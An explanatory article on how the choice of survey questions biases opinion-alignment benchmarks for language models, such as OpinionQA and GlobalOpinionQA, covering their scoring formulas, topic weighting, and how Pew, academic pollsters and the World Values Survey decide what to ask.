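# Question selection bias in opinion-alignment benchmarks built from survey archives

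## How opinion-alignment benchmarks work and where question selection enters

An opinion-alignment benchmark scores how closely a language model's answers to opinion questions match those of a population or group, such as the American public, Democrats, people over 65, or Russians. It does not grade answers as right or wrong, because a question such as whether gun laws are too loose has no correct answer. Researchers take the questions from a survey archive, a stored collection of past survey questions and the responses people gave. They then put the questions to the model and measure how much its answers differ from the survey responses.

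OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA set the pattern for these benchmarks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel, a group of about 10,000 people in the United States whom the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveys repeatedly. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

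Both benchmarks produce conclusions about whose views a model reflects. These conclusions depend on which questions the survey archives contained and which of those the benchmark builders kept. Question selection bias is error in such a conclusion caused by using questions that do not represent the disagreements the conclusion is about.

### One question from poll to score

In April 2017 Pew asked Americans how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April* (2017), 30 percent answered "A great deal", 29 percent "A fair amount", 27 percent "Not too much" and 13 percent "Not at all". These four shares are the public's opinion distribution on the question. The wave is one of the fifteen polls behind OpinionQA, whose builders compute such distributions from individual responses, using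 Pew's weights to correct for who ended up in the sample and leaving out refusals. They do the same for each of 60 demographic groups, which can differ a lot. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) reports that 43 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans answered "A great deal".

Researchers also need a distribution of answers from the model. Santurkar and colleagues show it the question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. They drop the refusal option and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Other researchers count answers instead. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), for example, draws 500 responses per question. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes a method in which the model produces free-text interview answers and a second language model sorts them into the survey's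 categories.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model assigns all its probability to "A great deal". OpinionQA measures the gap with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each share moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Here the 29 percent must move one step, the 27 percent two and the 13 percent three. Pew's rounded shares sum to 99, so the distance is (29 × 1 + 27 × 2 + 13 × 3) / 99, or 1.23. Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives 0.41, so the alignment on this question is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

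The alignment score is the average of such figures over all questions:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1} \right)$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two opinion distributions, usually a model's and a group's. $Q$ is the set of questions, $|Q|$ is its size, and $q$ is a single question. $\mathcal{WD}$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance with the options numbered 1 to $N$, where $N$ is the number of options on that question, excluding the refusal. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey options have an order. If everybody answered "A great deal", a model that answered "A fair amount" would be closer than one that answered "Not at all", but many common measures would score the two models the same. Where the last option is a hedge such as "Neither", they place it at the midpoint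 of the others.

GlobalOpinionQA compares a model $m$ with a country $c$:

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \Big( 1 - \mathrm{JSD}\big(P_m(O_q|q),\, P_c(O_q|q)\big) \Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $O_q$ is the set of options for question $q$. $P_m$ gives the model's probabilities over those options, and $P_c$ gives the share of the country's respondents who chose each one. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the mean of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to the average of the two. The order of the options does not affect it. $P_c$ exists only for questions that someone in the country answered, so the averages for two countries can cover different questions, even though the formula has a single $n$.

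The gun question, with four invented models and logarithms to base 2, comes out like this:

| Model's answer | One minus scaled Wasserstein distance (OpinionQA) | One minus Jensen-Shannon distance (GlobalOpinionQA) |
|---|---|---|
| All on "A great deal" | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| All on "A fair amount" | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| All on "Not at all" | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| A quarter on each option | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The two benchmarks use different scales, and they rank the models in the top two rows differently. The model in the last row, which has no leaning, beats the others easily because the public splits almost evenly on this question. On another Pew item from the same spring, 93 percent called freedom of speech essential to their own sense of freedom and 6 percent called it important but not essential. On that item, the evenly spread model scores only 0.53 on OpinionQA's measure, while a model that always picks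 "Essential" scores 0.97. So a benchmark of questions that divide the public and a benchmark of questions most people agree on can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

This is a practical worry because models often put nearly all their probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically assigned a probability above 0.99 to a single option. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, answered as invented US citizens and chose the same option in 97 to 100 percent of its answers on three of five Pew questions.

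### The average as a set of weights

Sort the questions into topics so that each belongs to exactly one. The alignment score can then be rewritten:

$$\mathcal{A} = \sum_{T} w_T\, \mathcal{A}_T, \qquad w_T = \frac{n_T}{|Q|}$$

$n_T$ is the number of questions on topic $T$, and $\mathcal{A}_T$ is the average alignment on them. The topic weight $w_T$ is the share of the alignment score that topic $T$ determines. When all questions count equally, it is the topic's share of the questions. OpinionQA has 73 questions on guns and 4 on abortion, so guns count about eighteen times as much. Nobody argued for this weighting; it arose because Pew had devoted a whole survey wave to guns.

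Counting every question equally is a convention, and Santurkar and colleagues give every topic the same weight instead when they measure how consistently a model aligns with the same group. The convention can determine which group a model appears closer to. Suppose a model is closer to group A than to group B by 0.05 on technology, and closer to B by 0.10 on religion. With eighty questions on technology and twenty on religion, the model is closer to A by 0.02 overall. With fifty of each, the same model and groups give a result closer to B by 0.025.

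Whether either result is biased depends on what the conclusion is meant to describe. A contested issue is a moral or political question on which substantial parts of a population disagree. The target set is all the contested issues that a conclusion is meant to cover, whether or not anyone has polled them. Coverage is the part of the target set on which the benchmark has at least one question. An issue outside coverage has a topic weight of zero, however strongly people disagree about it. Some weight also goes to questions outside any plausible target set. For example, one OpinionQA question asks how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded, which is a household habit.

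If $v_T$ is the weight a topic ought to have in the conclusion, the error from wrong weights is

$$\sum_T (w_T - v_T)\, \mathcal{A}_T$$

provided that the questions within each topic represent it fairly. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the error vanishes if the model matches the group equally well on every topic. Many readers of these benchmarks tacitly assume something close to that. Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, calls the assumption extrapolability: that alignment with a culture on a narrow set of issues predicts alignment with it on others. OpinionQA's own results give reason for doubt, since even its generally liberal models matched conservatives on religion. The weights $v_T$, meanwhile, cannot be read off any dataset. Somebody has to decide what the conclusion is about and defend the decision.

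### Errors that come from elsewhere

Three other faults can produce the same symptom, a wrong statement about whose views a model reflects, and they call for different repairs.

The human distribution depends on who was sampled. If a panel has too few members of some group, the true figure in the gun example may be 33 percent instead of 30. Pew recruits from a random sample of addresses and weights the answers to limit this error. Even a perfect sample would provide no data on an issue the questionnaire left out.

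Wording affects what a question measures, since a loaded phrase can push respondents towards one answer whatever they think of the issue. But it is not always obvious whether two questions differ only in wording or ask about different issues. In the same list as the item on legal access to guns, Pew asked about the ease of obtaining guns *illegally*, and 53 percent said that this contributes a great deal. The two items differ by one word, but they cover separate issues and have different answer distributions. A model that answers "A great deal" to both scores 0.59 on legal access and 0.79 on illegal access. A benchmark builder who keeps only one of them has therefore made a selection, even if neither has a wording problem.

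Prompting affects the model's distribution of answers. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten survey questions on values to twelve models while varying the random seed and the wording and tone of the instructions. In 49 of 117 valid pairs of model and question, this variation exceeded the spread between models that the questions were meant to measure. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that agreement with individual respondents also varies strongly with the method used to elicit the model's answers. The effect is not always large. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, GPT-6 Sol's average gap from the population was 31 percentage points on the human questionnaire, 33 with the options shuffled and 29 under a forced choice.

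An auditor can detect prompt error by rerunning the same questions under other prompts, but reruns cannot reveal that a question is missing. The two problems overlap when a model refuses to answer. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1-8B declined under every prompt to say whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, and they left the model off their cultural map. Had they averaged over the remaining questions, that model alone would have been scored without two of the set's most contested issues.

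### Two stages of selection

The pollster chooses which questions to field, and the benchmark's builder then chooses which of those to keep. Pew's staff follow events and pick issues they judge relevant to the public, the media and policymakers. For the World Values Survey, an international team of social scientists writes a master questionnaire, which is then translated and fielded in each country. Neither group chose its questions to test language models.

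The benchmark builder's choices also affect how much weight each topic gets. For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues picked fifteen polls from 2017 to 2021 because they covered a broad range of topics that might matter for uses of language models. They omitted questions whose phrasing depends on the respondent's previous answer. Where Pew had asked one question about a list, they turned each entry into a separate question. The item on legal access to guns belongs to a list of six possible causes of gun violence, so a list of that length can add six questions to the benchmark, where a single broad question would add one. The multiple-choice format also excludes open-ended questions. In the same wave, Pew asked gun owners to give any other reasons for owning a gun in their own words, and neither formula can use answers of that kind.

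Researchers continue to select questions after a benchmark is released. Santurkar and colleagues used 500 questions on which the groups under study often disagree to test whether prompts can steer a model towards a group's views. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) takes two questions per category from OpinionQA (38 in all) and the World Values Survey (40 in all), and adds 14 from a survey on science and health. Taking two from each category gives the categories equal weight within each source, which is a sensible correction if the categories are sensible, but it also means that only two questions represent each topic.

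### Why the builders turned to surveys

Earlier researchers tested models with questions they wrote themselves or with political quizzes. Santurkar and colleagues argued that opinion polls are better because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, each question comes with answers from different demographic groups to compare a model with, and the multiple-choice format fits easily into a prompt. Durmus and colleagues gave similar reasons for GlobalOpinionQA: a basis in rigorous social science, respondents from around the world, and answers that can be scored objectively. Researchers still choose surveys mainly because they make comparison convenient. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses the World Values Survey because it asks about values, covers 66 countries and regions, has been translated into more than 50 languages, and maintains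 continuity from wave to wave.

These are good reasons, and a list of questions that a researcher made up quickly would probably be worse. But they only justify individual questions. Experts may have found each question worth asking, but that does not make the whole collection proportionate to what people disagree about. Requiring human answers also limits the collection to issues that somebody has already paid to poll. Durmus and colleagues concede part of this, noting that the surveys were not designed for evaluating language models and so have limited validity for that purpose.

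Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They worried that exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable, and that a model that adapts to each group's views could deepen polarisation. Question selection is another reason for caution, though they did not state it. A developer who tunes a model to raise its alignment score gains most on the issues with the most questions. The same improvement per question raises the score eighteen times as much for guns as for abortion, and improvement on an issue that no pollster asked about does not raise it at all.

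## How United States pollsters decide what to ask

The topic weights of a benchmark built on American data result from pollsters' choices about what to ask in a limited number of surveys. They chose some topics because they were in the news, some because they belonged to a research programme, and some because an earlier pollster had asked about them. An auditor can often work out why pollsters asked a given question, but seldom why they left another topic out.

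### What gets a topic onto Pew's panel

Pew explains at length how it chooses respondents at random, but it describes no comparable procedure for choosing issues. Keeter, Pew's senior survey adviser, writes in *Public Opinion Polling Basics*, a short course on Pew's website, that a good poll should give everyone "an equal voice about the issues of the day". This makes respondents equal, but Pew's staff still decide which issues to ask about. Keeter also quotes the political scientist V.O. Key's definition of public opinion: "those opinions held by private persons which governments find it prudent to heed". Taken strictly, this definition would exclude any disagreement governments can safely ignore, but Pew's practice is broader. Keeter points out that a lot of polling deals with matters outside government, such as whether people believe in God, trust scientists or worry about misinformation.

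Unlike a commercial pollster, which needs customers, Pew Research Center has a standing source of money. In the acknowledgements to a report on the panel, it names The Pew Charitable Trusts as its parent organisation and primary funder. The primary funder may not be the only one, so an auditor should check the acknowledgements of the report in which a question appeared.

Pew's website groups its work under thirteen standing topics, including religion, race and ethnicity, science, family and relationships, and news habits. These topics probably explain many of the questions that have no obvious connection to the news, because researchers who study religion or family life need new data even when those subjects are not in the news. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes a study of parenting and the transition to adulthood that questioned only parents of young adults and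 people aged 18 to 34 in contact with a living parent. Answers to a question from such a study do not give a benchmark builder the opinion distribution of the whole public, even though the question is in the same archive as the others.

Pew can ask its panel only a limited number of questions. It typically sends out one or two surveys a month, or 12 to 24 a year, and pollsters often keep each one short so that respondents do not tire. Surveys about one large event can use up much of that space. In early March 2020 Pew fielded the first of nearly two dozen surveys about the coronavirus. If all of them had run on the panel at its usual pace, they would have filled one to two years of slots. The first survey asked how threatening the outbreak was, how much confidence people had in the government and the health community, and how well the news media were covering it. Later surveys covered the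 economic fallout, mental health, the importance of the internet and willingness to take a vaccine. A single event therefore produced questions under several of Pew's headings, and an auditor who sorts questions only by topic could miss that they came from the same event.

Keeter also says that growing concern among health experts and public officials prompted these surveys. The public may well have been worried by then too, but he does not say that this prompted them.

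### Academic and media polls

Pew Research Center takes some of its questions from other surveys. Its *Public Trust in Government* (2025) reports that 17 percent of Americans trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The National Election Study first asked this question in 1958. Now called the American National Election Studies, this academic survey repeats a core of questions from one election to the next so that researchers can follow change over time. Pew could report that trust had fallen from 22 percent a year earlier, and that the new figure was among the lowest in nearly seven decades, only because the question had stayed in use.

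The same policy makes it hard to remove old questions and add new ones. Researchers can use a question with a sixty-year record to track how opinion has changed, which they can't do with a question about a new dispute. The surveys therefore still reflect what an earlier generation thought mattered. This can be an advantage for a benchmark. Trust in government, for example, still divides people, and a benchmark's builder can use the older figures to check whether a model's answers are closer to those of 2025 or those of 1995. It becomes a problem when the builder treats the repeated questions as a list of today's disagreements.

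Pollsters who work for the media follow more recent events and work on a faster schedule. Rasmussen Reports' *Half of Adults Trust America's Banks* (2014) carries the company's slogan, "If it's in the news, it's in our polls". But the survey in that article shows that a question can stay in use after its subject has left the news. Thirty-one percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about losing money in a bank failure, which the company described as consistent with nearly six years of earlier findings, dating back to about the beginning of 2009, just after the financial crisis. The company was still asking the question at the end of 2014, long after the crisis, which added more entries to the archive.

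A media pollster can also ask its audience for questions. Morris's *All the poll questions readers suggested we ask in 2026* lists suggestions such as how the respondent's neighbours feel about President Trump, whether inflation has risen since last month, and why the country is heading in the right or wrong direction. This gives outsiders a say in the choice of questions, but these outsiders follow a polling newsletter, and several of their suggestions are again about the president or the economy.

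The volume of polling has also grown. In a history of the subject, Pew Research Center notes that pollsters asked "just a few questions" about Senator Joe McCarthy in the 1950s and about the Cuban Missile Crisis and the civil rights movement in the 1960s. Jimmy Carter's administration, in the late 1970s, was the first to face the thorough polling that later became routine. Few disputes have divided Americans as deeply as civil rights, but pollsters asked little about it because the polling industry was small. A benchmark builder would be wrong to infer from the small number of questions that the disagreement was minor.

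### Tracing one question

The original questionnaire is the best place to start when finding out why pollsters asked a question, because a benchmark's data file leaves out the surrounding questions. Pew publishes all its questionnaires. The neighbouring questions show whether the item belonged to a survey devoted to its topic or appeared among unrelated questions. The interview dates show which events happened around that time, the methodology statement shows who was asked the question, and the acknowledgements show who paid for the survey.

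The next step is to look for earlier versions. The Roper Center at Cornell University keeps a database called iPOLL, which holds over 700,000 questions from national surveys since 1935, according to re3data, a registry of research archives. Searching it for the wording of the trust question should lead back to the election study. If the oldest version of another question appeared within weeks of a disaster or a court ruling, that event probably prompted it. A research programme is a more likely source if the question appeared in an uneventful month alongside thirty others on the same subject.

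These are inferences from circumstances, and the auditor should record how strong each one is. Timing can mislead, since a pollster may have planned a survey on guns months before a shooting made it topical. None of these documents lists the topics the staff considered and dropped. To identify topics the polls left out, the auditor needs a list that someone compiled without looking at the polls.

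### Starting from the agenda

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty when they studied whether governments do what the public wants. They usually start with policies that pollsters asked about, note how many people supported each one, and check whether the government adopted it. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, examined what happens when researchers start with the issues on the national agenda and then look for polls about them.

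| | Starting from polls | Starting from the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in the average | Those with a poll question | Those before the government, where opinion data exist |
| An issue nobody polled | Never comes to the researcher's notice | Stays on the list as a gap |
| Share of issues without a question | Unknown | Countable |

His first analysis used hundreds of issues that were on the national agenda in the United States between 1947 and 2000. Public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did. On highly salient issues that attracted media attention, policies with more public support were less likely to be adopted. His second analysis, of published work, found that the pattern of responsiveness differed depending on whether the researcher had begun with survey data or with the legislative agenda. The "denominator" in the title is the full set of issues over which one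 calculates how often government follows opinion. Scholars often lack the data to cover that full set.

Barabas also found that surveys often include no question about a tangible policy option. In Pew's item on legal access to guns, for example, respondents make a judgement about causes, and a legislator could not turn their answers into a bill without knowing which restriction they would accept. Someone matching polls to the agenda could therefore count gun control as covered under a loose standard but missing under a strict one. The same ambiguity affects any claim that a benchmark "covers" an issue.

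These results matter here because the choice of starting point changed a conclusion about whose wishes count, and OpinionQA, like most research on responsiveness, started from the polls. However, the results concern laws, and they do not show that a language model's alignment with some group is too high or too low.

A survey can also take its questions directly from the legislative agenda. The Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey designed in 2005, asks Americans each year about five to seven important bills before Congress, and over two decades it has covered 103. Because its questions on these bills come from actual legislation, each is about a concrete policy option.

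### Why polled issues may be unusual

The sociologist Paul Burstein had argued earlier that estimates of the public's influence on policy are too high because pollsters concentrate on salient issues, the ones people pay attention to. Politicians have the strongest reason to respect public opinion on these issues, so an average over polled issues is weighted toward the cases where influence is greatest. Burstein's *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* therefore examines a random sample of policy proposals. He found that public opinion can prevail, though mostly on the small number of issues that people notice. Most proposals attracted very little political activity of any kind.

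The argument has a simple form. Let $s$ be the share of issues that pollsters have asked about, $a_P$ the average result on those issues, and $a_U$ the average on the rest. The average over all issues is $s\,a_P + (1-s)\,a_U$, so a researcher who reports only the polled issues is off by

$$a_P - \big(s\,a_P + (1-s)\,a_U\big) = (1-s)(a_P - a_U)$$

Suppose pollsters have asked questions on 40 of 100 issues, and policy agrees with the majority on 70 percent of those 40 and 50 percent of the other 60. Policy then agrees with the majority on 58 percent of all 100 issues, but an estimate based only on the polled issues would be 70 percent. Interviewing more people would not close this gap, because it comes from which issues the pollsters chose.

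The same derivation applies when $a$ is a model's alignment with a group. The alignment score is then $a_P$, and it differs from the average over the whole target set by the same amount. Alignment may also differ between polled and unpolled issues. Newspapers and websites heavily cover the topics that pollsters consider newsworthy, and models learn from such text, so a model may reproduce people's answers better on those topics than on obscure ones. This conjecture is hard to check because no human answers exist for the issues behind $a_U$.

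The evidence on salience conflicts, so the error may not always run in Burstein's direction. Hare and Monogan, in *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of immigration and health policy in the American states, cite an earlier finding by Lax and Phillips that policy matches opinion more often on salient issues. That finding supports Burstein, but the negative relationship Barabas found on issues with heavy media attention contradicts him. State and national politics may differ, or the researchers may have measured salience differently. Either way, benchmark builders cannot correct for the error by subtracting an estimate taken from this literature.

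It is risky to fix this by keeping only the questions on which groups disagree, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they chose 500 questions to test whether prompts could steer a model. A recent dispute over whether policy responds to public opinion illustrates the risk. The political scientist Martin Gilens had collected 1,779 potential policies that American polls asked about between 1981 and 2002. In the whole set, greater support within any income group made a policy more likely to pass, though the estimated relationship was stronger at the 90th income percentile (0.49) than at the 10th (0.31). But the preferences of these two groups were highly correlated (0.84), so it was hard to tell which group politicians were responding to. Gilens therefore kept only the policies on which the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, and concluded that policy was virtually unrelated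 to the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, traces this conclusion to the filter. The filter leaves two sets of policies, those that affluent people liked more than poor people did and those that they liked less. The policies that affluent people liked more were more likely to be adopted on average, and they also tended to have low support among the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore links low support among the poor to a high chance of adoption, which can hide a positive relationship between poor people's support and adoption within each set. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns thinks Gilens's data cannot settle whether rich and poor people have equal influence.

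It is reasonable for benchmark builders to look for disagreement, but filtering questions by the gap between two groups also changes the relationship between the groups' answers. Builders who use such a filter should publish the results for the unfiltered questions alongside the filtered ones.

A list of issues taken from Congress also omits some. According to *Agenda Democracy* (2023), a review of the research, scholars of agenda formation usually focus on how elites or limited collective attention restrict agendas. A moral dispute that legislators prefer to avoid could be missing from both the polls and the congressional agenda, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

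### Bourdieu's objection and the pollsters' reply

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, a talk given in January 1972, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that the problems pollsters pose are subordinate to political interests, and that these interests shape both what the answers mean and how people use them after publication. He called the poll "an instrument of political action" and suggested that its most important function might be to create the illusion that a public opinion exists as the sum of individual opinions. He said he wanted to examine the assumptions behind polls, not denounce them mechanically. He questioned several of these assumptions, including that everybody has an opinion to give and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

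Bourdieu's best evidence came from the archives of several French polling agencies, where he and his colleagues collected every question about education. They found around twenty from the years 1960 to 1968, and more than two hundred from after May 1968, when student protests and strikes shook the government. He was speaking less than four years later, so the yearly rate had risen about twentyfold. French people had sent their children to school throughout the decade, but Bourdieu thought education attracted pollsters once it had become a problem for those in power. The pollsters then put that problem to people who might never have framed it that way.

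The count shows that the supply of questions followed the political upheaval of May 1968, but not that ordinary people were indifferent, because the upheaval may also have changed what parents and students worried about. Bourdieu also charged that pollsters collect opinions people did not hold until someone asked. Keeter, himself a pollster, partly supports this charge when he writes that a surprising number of polls ask people about topics they have never thought about or know little about. The opinion distribution on such a topic consists partly of answers people made up on the spot, and a model can match those answers closely without reflecting anyone's considered view.

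Pollsters can reply that they follow public concern and have a way to find out what it is. Gallup has long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. The question is open-ended, so respondents choose the subject themselves, and records of their answers go back to the 1940s. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that polls only impose topics from above, but it is a weaker defence of the whole collection of questions.

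When pollsters ask people to name the most important problem, the answers tend to cluster on a few topics. *Web site tracks congressional, presidential priorities* (2010), which describes a University of Texas database of what Congress and presidents have worked on since 1947, reports that the public has generally named either national defence or the economy. The question also differs from asking what people disagree about. Someone may care a great deal about abortion but be content with the current law, and so consider it an important issue but not a problem. *Income Inequality and Opinion Expression Gap in the American Public* points out that researchers have relied heavily on this question while mostly neglecting which people answer "don't know" to it over the years. If those people differ from the rest, pollsters who use the answers to decide what to ask will reflect the concerns of only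 part of the public.

Politicians may have prompted these concerns. *Who Leads?*, a study of how legislators and the public direct their attention, cites research by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner that found a strong correlation between the problems people name and the share of congressional hearings on the same subjects, including the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. This fits the pollsters' account, in which citizens worry and politicians respond, but it fits equally well with citizens picking up subjects that politicians raise, or with a recession alarming both at once. Most of this research uses monthly surveys, which are too infrequent to show who moved first when attention can shift within a day.

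Cavari and Freedman compared public priorities in the United States and Israel. They describe those priorities as responding to events, the political environment and the way media and elites present issues. They also found that social and demographic differences explain some of the variation in what people consider important. Both points count against treating the most-named problems as an independent guide to what pollsters should ask. A pollster who follows public concern is partly following the media and politicians indirectly, and the national ranking obscures differences between the groups a benchmark compares. A pollster who followed the ranking would also write another question about the economy long before writing a first question about a moral dispute that hardly anyone ranks first.

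## How cross-national surveys decide what to ask

People who design a survey for dozens of countries need questions that make sense in all of them, so they tend to ask about general subjects such as religion, family and trust instead of following the news in one country. GlobalOpinionQA takes 86 percent of its questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 14 percent from the World Values Survey, and the two programmes choose their questions differently. The World Values Survey has the better documented history, and one theory of how values change strongly influenced its questions.

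### From sixteen Western countries to a world survey

The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study. The European Values Study's *Survey 1981* credits the project to Jan Kerkhofs of the Catholic University of Leuven and Ruud de Moor of Tilburg University. A technical group of eight developed the questionnaire, and six of them worked at polling institutes in London, Allensbach and Paris. The first survey covered 16 countries, all in western Europe or North America.

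Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, extended the work to the rest of the world. *World Values Survey*, a catalogue entry from the International Household Survey Network, lists him as the survey's founder and its president until 2013. *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, a funding proposal from the Institute for Social Research, describes "substantial leadership from the United States" in 1981 and support from the National Science Foundation.

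Inglehart wanted to test a theory of modernisation in which religion and traditional authority lose influence as societies industrialise. Later, when more people grow up taking survival for granted, they care less about economic and physical security and more about self-expression and quality of life, priorities that Inglehart called post-materialist. The World Values Survey brochure *Values Change the World* (about 2008) adds that these values help democracy to emerge.

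To test this theory, researchers must ask the same questions in rich and poor countries and repeat them for decades. They also need questions whose answers would show the predicted change, such as how important God is, whether men should have first claim on scarce jobs, and whether divorce is justifiable. These requirements explain much of the questionnaire, but the answers did not have to support the theory. The brochure itself reports that data from some 20 countries showed almost no convergence of values between 1981 and 2007.

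### Who proposes and approves questions today

An association of researchers runs the World Values Survey. The survey's *WVS Association (WVSA)* page lists an Executive Committee, a Scientific Advisory Committee and a General Assembly. The Executive Committee revises the questionnaire before each wave. It called for eighth-wave proposals in *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*, a notice from the International Political Science Association. The committee planned to repeat about 150 questions, or 60 percent of the questionnaire, and to divide the remaining 100 to 120 places among four or five new topics.

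Anyone could propose a topic, but the committee named some it especially wanted, including climate change, authoritarianism, misinformation and the polarisation of values. It also required that each question had been tested in earlier surveys or pilots, that the questions apply globally, and that most of them be relevant to every adult. The questionnaire generally has no open-ended questions.

These rules affect how much weight each topic gets. A new topic that gets an equal share of the places receives 20 to 30 questions, roughly a tenth of the questionnaire. Researchers who already study a subject and have money for a pilot are much better placed to propose such a block than people who know only that their country is arguing about something. For the seventh wave, for example, the Electoral Integrity Project helped develop questions on how well elections are run, according to its *World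 Values Survey*. The World Values Survey's master questionnaire for that wave has ten questions on this, including whether officials count votes fairly and whether rich people buy elections, compared with one on the death penalty.

The United Nations became another influence. In 2015, members of the Executive Committee met UN officials in New York to discuss using surveys to monitor the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty and inequality. In *Using opinion surveys to monitor the U.N.'s Sustainable Development Goals*, published by Good Authority, Pippa Norris showed how this could work in Ghana with questions from the sixth wave, such as how often the respondent's family had gone without food or a cash income. Some of the questions now used to monitor the goals were therefore written before the goals were set.

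The master questionnaire for the seventh wave labels one question as part of this cooperation: how much the political system allows "people like you to have a say in what the government does". Kizilova, who headed the survey's secretariat, reported in *Measuring inclusive participation and beyond* that the question was piloted in 40 countries. Kizilova also counted more than 200 indicators in the survey that could help monitor the goals. Some measure circumstances, such as going without food. Like the OpinionQA question about loaded guns at home, these fall outside any plausible target set.

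### One text, many languages

The World Values Survey described an English master text in its record of an early release of the seventh wave. Its record of a later release also lists Arabic, Russian and Spanish versions. The extra master languages reduce translation from English, but they do not change which issues the survey covers.

National teams may replace some names when they translate the questionnaire. They can ask about confidence in mosques or temples instead of churches, and about the African Union or the Arab League instead of the European Union. They add their country's political parties and adapt the list of religious denominations. Interviewers must then read each question exactly as written and in the set order.

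In the pilot, Kizilova found that the phrase "having a say" was interpreted differently across languages, which affected the meaning of the whole question. Translators also struggled to keep the top two answers distinct, because many languages have no clear way to express the small difference between them. A model that answers the English version may therefore be answering a slightly different question from the one people heard in another country.

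### The cultural map and its ten items

The survey's best-known product is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which Inglehart developed with the political scientist Christian Welzel. It places each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects how important religion is. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how much people prioritize individual autonomy over security.

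Vivid Maps' *Inglehart–Welzel Cultural Map* explains that the axes come from a factor analysis of ten indicators. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many answers. The standard version of the map uses these ten:

| Axis | Answer that moves a country towards the traditional or survival end | Wave 7 question |
|---|---|---|
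| Traditional or secular-rational | God is very important in my life | 164 |
| | Children should learn obedience and religious faith more than independence and determination | 8, 14, 15, 17 |
| | Abortion is never justifiable | 184 |
| | I am very proud of my nationality | 254 |
| | Greater respect for authority would be a good thing | 45 |
| Survival or self-expression | Order and stable prices matter more than having a say and free speech | 154, 155 |
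| | I am not very happy | 46 |
| | I would never sign a petition | 209 |
| | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 182 |
| | You need to be very careful in dealing with people | 57 |

The ten indicators use 14 of the 290 numbered questions in the core questionnaire. Not all of them concern moral or political disputes. For example, one indicator covers happiness, which is a state of mind, and another covers signing a petition, an action that may also depend on whether it is safe.

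The index of materialist and post-materialist values shows how the theory determines what counts as a difference in values. Respondents choose the most important and second most important of four goals for their country: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose the other two count as post-materialists, and those who choose one goal from each pair count as mixed.

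Two people who choose order first and prices second fall into the same category on Inglehart's indicator, even if one wants more police and the other wants religious courts. Someone who normally cares most about free speech may choose prices because inflation has just doubled the cost of food, so their answer can change even if their values have not. The question records only the division between security and self-expression because that is the division that matters in Inglehart's theory.

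The map also depends on differences between countries rather than disagreements within them. According to the brochure, the two axes explain more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance on key variables. If every country splits evenly on an issue, the national averages are identical, so the issue contributes nothing to an analysis of those averages even though it divides people everywhere. A researcher who picks questions because they separate countries on the map can easily miss such an issue.

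The survey's leaders interpret the map in moral terms. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), they write that human belief systems "boil down to" the map's two dimensions and that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". Someone who thinks the spread of secular values is a loss would hardly call it progress. The survey still counts that person's answers, but its framework treats their position as an earlier stage of that progression.

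### How Pew chooses for its Global Attitudes surveys

Pew's own staff in the United States choose the topics, questions and countries for each Global Attitudes survey, with no general assembly of national teams. The countries change from year to year. The staff can respond to events faster than an academic network that revises its questionnaire once per wave.

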